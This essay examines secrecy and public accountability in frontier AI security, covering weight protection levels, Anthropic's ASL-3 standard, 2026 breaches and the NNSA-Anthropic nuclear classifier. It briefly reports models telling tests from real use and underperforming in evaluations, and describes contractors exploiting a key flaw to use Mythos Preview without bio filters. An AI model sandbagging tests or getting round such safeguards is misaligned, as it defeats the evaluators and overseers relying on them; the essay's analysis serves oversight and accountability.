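# Frontier AI security and public accountability: how governments and laboratories handle secret evidence

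## What is kept secret about frontier AI, and who is owed an account

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models and keep much of what they know about them private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and that outsiders often know none of this. Governments also keep secrets about frontier AI. They have intelligence about foreign hackers that companies lack, and some of their tests use classified information, which the law restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know.

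Governments have begun to share warnings about threats with AI companies, which in turn let officials test models that few others have used. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Decisions about who may use a model, and when, come to depend on safety evidence: the test results, incident records, risk assessments and security findings that bear on whether a model or its developer is dangerous. Most people affected by those decisions will never see that evidence. Some of the secrecy is plainly justified, but it is hard to say how much, and how anyone can hold decision-makers to account for what they do in secret.

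### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

Training a model means adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Whoever has the weights has nearly everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent of computing to process a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Training costs have since risen into the hundreds of millions of dollars, which increases the amount a thief would save.

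Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. This lets them watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or fix a fault for every user at once. They can do none of this with a copy that somebody else runs. When a developer publishes weights, Bengio and colleagues explain, platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can later remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running it, sharing it and training the safeguards out of it. The same is true of stolen weights, though the stolen model would probably be more capable and its new owner would have no reputation or business to protect.

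As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. This is fairly weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company whose weights were stolen would have reasons to keep quiet. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

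The know-how behind a model's weights is harder to contain than the weights themselves, which are a single digital object that a company can lock up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this know-how sits in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and that some of it can escape through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It is worth stealing because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the amount needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. To protect this know-how, a laboratory has to restrict what its employees say. Such restrictions can also silence an employee who wants to report that the company is breaking its own safety commitments, and CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,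 has called for a secure line to a government body for such reports.

### Three kinds of information

"AI security information" covers things that have little in common, so it makes little sense to ask whether it should be secret as a whole. Some of it describes a laboratory's defences, such as how its network is laid out, which staff can reach the weights and what sets off an alarm. An attacker can use such details directly, while an ordinary citizen can do almost nothing with them. RAND accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share. Its researchers add that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threats can have consequences far beyond the company, so policymakers need some common understanding of what a company's measures achieve. The setup and weaknesses of a particular laboratory need protection, but a good deal of other information about attacks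 and defences can be public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, have published a list of 44 ways an adversary might get at a laboratory's know-how, with matching defences.

Other secrets are dangerous technical findings, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, an unrepaired flaw that a model has found in widely used software, or a model's correct answer about a step in making a pathogen. The case for keeping these secret is strong because secrecy protects people outside the laboratory, but whoever has to fix the problem needs the finding too. The need for secrecy is also often temporary. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has repaired it, although a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous for as long as it works.

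Another category is conclusions, such as whether a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, whether its safeguards held up in testing, or whether the developer kept to its own safety policy. An attacker usually learns little from a conclusion without the supporting details, but a customer, a legislator or a judge may learn what they most need to know. The governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that classification should protect specific technical findings, while the existence, length and outcome of a government review should stay public.

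Attackers gain less, and the public gains more, from findings than from details of defences, and the same is true of conclusions compared with findings. These categories overlap, though. Publishing the conclusion that "this model can break into industrial control systems" could also attract misuse by anyone who has access to the model. CSET grants that a government may want to keep others guessing about what frontier models can do, at least temporarily, while policymakers prepare a response. That is a reason to delay disclosure or use vaguer wording, but a poor reason never to disclose whether a model passed.

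### The legal forms of secrecy

The strictest form in the United States is classification, under rules from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the harm that disclosure could do to national security, and the size of the harm sets the level:

| Level | Harm that disclosure could reasonably cause |
|---|---|
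| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

The subject must also fall within one of eight categories. Those closest to AI are cryptology, scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify the information, the official should leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official should choose the lower one.

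The US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A test result that a company obtained independently on its own machines does not become classified merely because it is alarming, though the government's own result on the same model can be classified. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, should move a small secret portion into an annex. A public verdict with a secret technical appendix would therefore not be unusual.

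The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, or to restrain competition. These rules address most worries about secrecy on paper, but the people best placed to notice a violation are those who already hold the document. They may challenge its classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution if they do. A rival company that suspects unfair treatment has to request documents without knowing what they contain.

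Companies rely on trade secret law. In the United States, it protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it private. Model weights easily fit that description, and a company may argue that an unflattering test result does too. The company does not have to describe how disclosure would harm the nation, and the protection has no fixed end date. Officials who receive confidential commercial information, meaning trade secrets and other business information that a company keeps private, must usually protect it too.

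Other rules protect information that companies give the government voluntarily. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts confidential commercial information. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 gives stronger protection to qualifying security information that a company submits voluntarily. Agencies may not release it on request, and if the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Congress may still receive it. Whether an AI laboratory's submission qualifies depends on its connection to critical infrastructure. Such rules are meant to help officials learn more, but they limit what courts and the public can do with the information.

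### What it means to owe an account

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the word's loose use in politics, where it often means openness or good behaviour. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional body. The consequence might be a fine, a resignation or a ruined reputation, and somebody other than the forum may impose it, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act. Bovens argues that if no consequence is possible, the actor is only providing information.

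By this standard, a company that publishes a safety report has not yet accounted for anything, because nobody in particular has to read the report, question its claims or act on it. Transparency helps only in that it can supply a forum with material. A closed hearing before legislators who hold the right clearances, can demand answers and can cut the budget would meet every part of the definition, even if the public never learned what was said. Secrecy is therefore compatible with accountability, but it reduces the number of forums that can hold anyone to account.

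Which forums matter depends on who is deciding. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but the scheme also fits companies fairly well. An AI company may have to answer to a court when someone claims harm, to a regulator where a statute provides for one, and less formally to auditors, customers and investors. An agency answers to the minister or president above it, to the legislature, and to inspectors and judges. Legislators answer to voters. A court asks whether conduct met a legal standard, which often depends on expert analysis. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, expected government evaluations of AI models to weigh heavily in such cases, but this is possible only if the court may read them. A legislative committee is more likely to ask whether a programme works and whether officials are staying within their powers.

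A company that shares its test results with an agency in confidence becomes more answerable to that agency. But if the legislature cannot find out what the agency did with the results, voters cannot judge whether their representatives supervised the agency properly. Joint decisions make this worse. Bovens describes "the problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision, or therefore whom to blame. When a company and an agency decide together whether to release a model, the company can point to the government's review, and the government can reply that the review was voluntary and the decision was the company's.

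### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The best argument for secrecy is that officials cannot take back information once they have released it, whereas anything they wrongly withhold can still be released later. Where publication would help an attacker, they can reasonably lean toward withholding information.

Another argument for secrecy is that if a developer can train a model on the exact test questions, the model may look harmless on that test without having become any safer. In support of this concern, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed during evaluation in experiments. This is a reason to hide the questions, but not the subjects of the test or its result. Medical students, for example, may know an exam's syllabus and pass rate without having seen the questions. De Mooy gives a precedent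 from export control, where the US government published thresholds such as the bit length of encryption but kept its assessment methods classified. She concedes that developers can also design models to stay under a published threshold, at least one based on computing power, so she would use it only as an initial screen, followed by tests of dangerous capabilities.

The argument for secrecy that is hardest to answer is that disclosure could make companies less cooperative, because it applies even when only conclusions are published. CSET observes that companies may resist disclosing advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and incidents to protect their reputations. A company that expects its worst result to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has a reason to share less or test less. It is hard to know how many companies would withdraw, since all of them have an interest in overstating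 how likely they are to do so. The argument also depends heavily on sharing being voluntary. A legislature can compel disclosure, though a company may then hand over only the minimum and have its lawyers write it.

However, testers make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure, and that opaque methods and undisclosed datasets make the quality of a test hard to judge. Fewer people can check a secret test for errors, so if it wrongly clears a dangerous model or holds back a harmless one, the mistake may go uncorrected.

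Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. De Mooy makes this point about early access to new models in the United States, which roughly 100 organisations received in August 2026 under no published criteria. The selection may have been fair, but nobody outside the process could distinguish it from a corrupt one.

Zelikow and colleagues hold that companies should not judge their own work, which is a reason to bring in government evaluators. They also hold that democratic governance should weigh a model's risks against its benefits, with evaluators informing that decision rather than making it. If the evidence never leaves the evaluators, the decision tends to stay with them too, and the public has to trust people with a stake in the outcome.

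Some of these objections can be addressed without publishing the evidence. A cleared reviewer, someone independent of the decision who may see the protected evidence, could catch an error while that evidence stayed secret. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot even if every test result stayed secret. To trust the decision, people need to know at least that a reviewer exists and was free to disagree.

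### Five questions

De Mooy drew up five questions for one American framework, about which models it covers, how long a review may last, who gets access, how a developer can contest a decision and what the public will learn. A somewhat more general set fits any decision that rests on secret safety evidence, whether a company or a government makes it:

1. Is it public that the test or decision took place?
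2. Are the criteria public?
3. Does anyone independent of the decider see the full evidence?
4. What reaches the public, and when?
5. What can anyone do if the decision is wrong?

A forum cannot ask about a decision it does not know exists, so a "no" to the first question usually determines the answers to the others. "Criteria" in the second question means the kinds of capability that count and the standard of proof, which officials can state without revealing the test items. The third question is easy to answer too generously. A second office in the same agency is not independent, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays is only partly independent. Timing matters in the fourth question because people can act on a notice issued before release, whereas annual statistics come too late for any particular model.

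In many systems, the answer to the fifth question favours developers over the public. If the government wrongly holds back a model, the developer knows, loses money and can hire lawyers. The people put at risk when a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous model are not told of the mistake, and often would have no way to complain if they found out.

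## Protecting model weights at the laboratories

The details of how a laboratory guards its model weights are probably the easiest secrets in frontier AI to justify. But a laboratory with poor security can give the same reason for withholding them as one with good security, so outsiders cannot judge a laboratory's security by what it withholds.

Most of the protection is fairly ordinary. A company keeps few copies of the weights, limits which people and programs can reach them, records every access, guards its buildings and pays outsiders to try to break in. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. RAND points out that a single extra copy on a less secure machine can defeat an otherwise sound system. The measures also slow research, so a company has to decide which attackers to defend against.

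### RAND's five levels

Much of the discussion of that decision starts from a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could manage each one. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

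| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

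Each security level (SL) includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 requires keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection except when customers are using the model, and the specialised hardware needed to serve customers that securely did not yet exist. Companies also lack knowledge that governments have. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defences around published cases will therefore underestimate what such attackers can do.

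The experts largely agreed about RAND's security levels SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. RAND did not intend its levels as a compliance regime and warned that experts might disagree about which real systems meet them, so competent people could dispute a company's claim to have reached SL4 even after a full inspection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which builds on RAND's work, sets out requirements for the top level, which should reduce such disagreement somewhat.

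### What Anthropic's standard covers

Of the 12 leading developers' safety policies available in December 2025, 11 promise to protect model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These policies describe intentions, and the public has to rely largely on estimates of what companies actually do. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, though it credits Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4. It finds less public detail about OpenAI.

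Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023. This voluntary policy ties stronger protection to more dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company activated the policy's ASL-3 standard for a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need time to copy them out, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

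Under the version of the policy then in force, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included activists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. The policy excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

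Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists employees among the attackers it covers, but a footnote excludes those best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion originally applied only to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard still covers employees who would first have to get around the access rules. This seems to fall short of RAND's SL3, which should stop a disgruntled employee whatever their access. Anthropic disclosed the change and called it minor, but readers need the definition to see how much it excluded.

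Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories may learn little from a chatbot, but it is less convincing for theft in general. CSET warns that the Chinese Communist Party could quickly adapt stolen weights to its own ends, which might be commercial or military without involving a forbidden weapon. Anthropic's reasoning also becomes weaker as models improve.

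In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and began to publish dated security goals. It intends to keep protections at least as rigorous as ASL-3, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) concedes that the company cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz correctly complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are public goals, not commitments, but outsiders can at least see when the company misses or changes one. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old targets, shows that the company postponed a study of isolated networks from May to September. In May it also doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It had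 also built prototypes, but outsiders cannot check whether they work.

There is little outside verification of how laboratories protect model weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report devotes about two of its more than 100 pages to security controls. METR (2026) reviewed the part of that report about AI automating research, but did not cover weight security. The ASL-3 standard calls for plans for independent testing, but the findings go to management. Independent audits of security claims are developing.

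The public version of the roadmap also contains redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic shares the full text with its board, every full-time employee, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one employee could presumably read all of it, so the redactions probably hinder ordinary criminals more than states. But sharing the text this widely helps accountability, because any employee can compare what the company tells the public with what it tells its staff. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers.

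The most valuable weights may belong to a model that few outsiders have used. Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its best released one and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Yet companies seldom promise extra security for internal models. OpenAI is an exception, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, because its policy requires additional safeguards during development for models that reach its highest danger category. The essay notes that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would place them in that category.

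### Three incidents in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* refers to reports that an unauthorised group reached the model the same day through access Anthropic had given to a contractor. The essay does not name the contractor or the group.

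Anthropic gave more detail in a risk report in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous answers about biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, contained the problem within 90 minutes, and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

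The dates and the model suggest that both accounts describe the same breach, though they differ about who got in. If so, the public heard of the breach within weeks but waited about four months to learn from Anthropic how long it had lasted and which filters were missing. Anthropic could at least cut these people off, because they had access to the model but no copy of its weights.

In October the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, reaching salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the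 rules of its bug bounty program, while Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards. Both companies have reputations to defend, so outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the intrusion was.

The third incident involved an alleged insider. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a device would record conversations, through which know-how can leak. The prosecution also allows a court to examine evidence that a company might otherwise keep secret.

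No company has said it lost weights in these incidents, but the public has to rely on the companies' own investigations for this. In both Anthropic cases, the route in was through a supplier, and people outside Anthropic found it. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to report certain incidents to officials, largely in confidence, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

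### What the government offers

Governments know most about the state attackers that ASL-3 leaves out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies.

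These partnerships may include threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how they work and what signs they leave. An agency might know that a foreign service is interested in one of a laboratory's suppliers, which the laboratory would be unlikely to discover from its own records. Agencies may also help test a company's defences in joint exercises. At SL4 and above, RAND wanted testers with intelligence-agency experience, and few such people work in the private sector.

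Agencies may also help vet staff, since they can check records that no employer has. They may help secure the data centres that hold the weights, and support research that companies cannot do alone. Help with data centres is becoming more relevant to Anthropic, which added their physical security to its goals in October as it built more of its own.

Little of this work will be visible. The memorandum is public, but it ordered a classified annex within 90 days. Its provision on partnerships does not require agencies to publish which companies have joined, what help they received or whether their defences improved. Its accountability provisions make commanders and agency heads responsible, and they answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Congress may oversee the data-centre work, but the memorandum does not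 oblige agencies to report to Congress about it.

Vetting could also be unfair to individuals. If classified records lead an agency to advise a company against hiring someone, that person may never learn why, and the memorandum gives them no way to contest the advice.

The agencies offering security help to the laboratories are also their customers. Under the memorandum, they are to obtain the most advanced models "without delay" and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A company that sells to the Pentagon may therefore find it awkward to refuse a voluntary security partnership. An agency that relies on a company's model also has some reason to keep quiet about that company's weaknesses.

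### Who would see the shared information

Several policy groups have proposed ways for companies and agencies to share more information. The proposals differ mainly in how much of it outsiders would see.

CSET's proposals would give the public the most information. It wants the NSA and CAISI (the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, renamed CAISSI in 2026) to explore how companies could reach the highest levels of security. It accepts that agencies cannot share intelligence that would reveal their sources, but they can still share what they have learned from running secure facilities. CSET also wants companies to publish how they assess and reduce risks, with enough evidence for outside experts to form their own opinions, and wants Congress to compel them if necessary. It says the public should also know who has access to the most powerful capabilities.

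*After Mythos*, a playbook by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would give intelligence agencies a more central role. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would become the hub for information about AI risks, with CAISI supplying what it learns from companies. The NSA would extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers and data centres. Agencies and companies would receive warnings through channels at suitable levels of classification, so the public would see very little of them. The playbook also recommends that the government accredit outside organisations to check developers. The public might see the results, and customers could treat these organisations' approval as a mark of quality.

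The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body, already runs a private channel for its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole (2026), argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. The forum publishes general guidance, which is useful, but the public probably will not learn from it which member had which problem. Meserole also asked the government to clarify when information that companies volunteer might become public. The request is reasonable, but the government could meet it just as well with a blanket promise of secrecy as with a sensible rule on disclosure.

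*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) gives the most detailed plan, for an AI Threat Fusion Center where staff with security clearances would combine classified intelligence with reports from companies. The centre would start with biological threats, because cyber defenders already have better ways to share information. Companies would help govern the centre and would report suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and evidence of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Hersman wants strong protection for civil liberties and oversight written into law, on the model of the National Counterterrorism Center, but does not propose regular reports to the public.

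Hersman would also bar agencies from using the shared threat data to punish companies. That would encourage companies to report their lapses, but officials could then learn of serious negligence and be unable to act, which would not be accountability on Bovens's definition. A narrower rule that protected the report itself but left regulators free to establish the same facts by other means might work better.

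Intelligence agencies use "tear lines" to separate the most secret part of a report from a version that more people may read. Hersman's plan would use them to get warnings to company staff with lower clearances. The centre could also add an unclassified version for the public, stating how many warnings it had issued, how many companies had received them and how many had acted on them. These totals would reveal no sources, and they would let legislators ask whether the centre was doing any good.

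### Could laboratories publish their security status?

Even with this sharing, the public might not learn how well a particular laboratory protects its weights. The laboratory could publish a short status report with the security level it has reached, the date of its last outside test and the number of weaknesses testers have reported that it has not yet fixed. Whether publishing each item is safe depends on what an attacker could do with it. The date of a test is almost no use to an attacker, but one who knows how much data can leave a network before an alarm sounds can stay below that limit.

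A laboratory's security level is a little more revealing. RAND has published the measures it recommends at each level, so an attacker could guess what a laboratory at SL3 still lacks. But Anthropic has already said publicly that ASL-3 does not cover targeted state attacks, and the attackers who could exploit a gap between SL3 and SL4 are also the most able to find it themselves.

A more serious problem is that if every laboratory published its security level, thieves would know which one to try first. The comparison would also put pressure on the weakest laboratory to improve. Laboratories could report their levels to officials immediately and to the public after a fixed delay, which would give the weakest time to improve.

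The number of open findings is the least useful of the three. It does not distinguish a trivial fault from a disastrous one, and a company could lower it by hiring a less thorough tester. A sudden rise might also encourage attackers to look for the cause. The share of serious findings not fixed on time would be more useful, especially if published a few months late. The date of the last test also means little unless the public knows who ran it and whether they tried to reach the weights or only the office network.

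Anthropic has already published information that would help an attacker more than any of these figures. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) draws attention to the company's admission that its offline monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. A dishonest employee could do more with that than with the date of an audit. The admission was still worth making, because the board and the public learned from it where protection was incomplete. But after that disclosure, it is hard to argue that a bare status report would be too dangerous.

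The public would still need someone with inside access to confirm the figures. The report should also include confirmed cases of unauthorised access, with a deadline for disclosing them. Without this requirement, Anthropic could have published an accurate and reassuring report in April 2026 while contractors were using Mythos Preview with a key they should not have had.

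## Testing private models against classified nuclear knowledge

In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether people could use Anthropic's Claude models to help develop such weapons. The work led to a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already flagging suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons.

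Each partner needed information that the other had to withhold. Anthropic could not write a good test alone, because the details of weapon design that matter most are classified. The NNSA knew those details but could not search users' conversations for signs of misuse, because Anthropic had to protect them. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark for hacking ability raises a similar problem, but nuclear secrets also fall under an unusually strict law.

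### Information that is secret from the start

The ordinary classification rules do not cover what a company discovers independently, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes much further by creating a category called Restricted Data. Under the Department of Energy's official definition, *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are facts that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

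Unlike ordinary information, which an official has to act to classify, Restricted Data is secret until an official acts to make it public. The statute, reproduced on the federal site GovInfo, requires a continuous review to find data that the government can release without undue risk. If the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, the Defense Department has to agree, and the president settles any disagreement. The NNSA therefore could not give Anthropic weapon secrets just because it judged that they would be useful.

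Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the law also covers weapon information from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working alone who has never seen a government document. A person can go to prison for communicating or receiving Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

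In 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had based the article on public information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Later that year a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress a secret that someone has worked out from public sources.

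Language models are good at combining scattered public facts, which is what the government took Morland to court for doing. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data if it did the same. They add that Warren more or less assumed the magazine had "reason to believe" its article could cause harm once the government had shown that it could. An AI company that has publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models would find it even harder to claim ignorance. But Warren's decision offers limited support for these conclusions, because it was a trial judge's preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts, in a case the government abandoned.

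Even so, a company's lawyers would have reason to worry about tests of its own model. If engineers asked the model for a workable weapon design and it produced one, the transcript stored on the company's servers could itself be Restricted Data. The engineers would probably not be able to tell whether the design would work, and they could not safely send it to an outside physicist to check. Both problems get worse as models improve.

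The government has a stronger claim to do this testing than it has in most fields. In October 2024 the Biden administration's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified and unclassified tests, some with Restricted Data. The plan included automated tests and an interface through which human experts could probe a model. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, the department leads this testing for the US government through the NNSA. CSET reports that CAISI and the national laboratories have also used classified datasets to assess chemical and biological risks, so the nuclear work may serve as a precedent.

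### How the NNSA and Anthropic worked around the secrets

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed this was a first for a frontier model. The staff were red teaming the models, a practice in which experts try to make a system fail. They could ask questions that Anthropic's employees were not allowed to know and judge answers those employees could not have assessed.

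Red teaming could show the NNSA how Claude would respond to a skilled questioner, but not which Anthropic customers were asking such questions. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the partners began building a way to do that after about a year. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, so the team could learn what to look for without learning all the reasons.

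Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could assess conversations in real time. It tested the classifier on synthetic conversations because showing the NNSA real ones would have exposed its users. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and the partners repeated the cycle.

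By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were harder to classify than the test data. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic then used hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test of whether the system was switched on and could recognise deliberately worrying prompts, but it provides little evidence that the classifier would catch a patient adversary who takes care to sound like a student.

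Anthropic found the gap between a security agency and a private company harder to overcome than the technical problems. The method overcame it with fairly modest resources. Its weakness is that Anthropic depends on the NNSA for the content of the rule. If an indicator is out of date or far too broad, the company may see the false alarms but not necessarily understand what the indicator was meant to catch, so it cannot easily fix the indicator.

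The partnership also had a commercial side. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the NNSA had been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings. A supplier that hopes for government work has reason to cooperate on safety tests, but also to present the results favorably.

### What the test results can support

Anthropic reported that, in its preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic said only that it used "hundreds" of prompts, but FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gave the number as more than 300.

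Those figures are enough to estimate how many of the prompts were harmless. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a missed weapons prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts were weapons prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that is about 220 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones. Rounding in the published figures could change the number of harmless prompts by several either way.

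Finding no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is a good start, but it cannot show that false alarms are rare enough. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent harmless prompts is (1 − r)^n. Rates that put this chance below 5% are hard to reconcile with the result, so the upper bound is the rate at which the chance equals 5%. That rate is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For 80 prompts, the bound is 3/80, or 3.75%.

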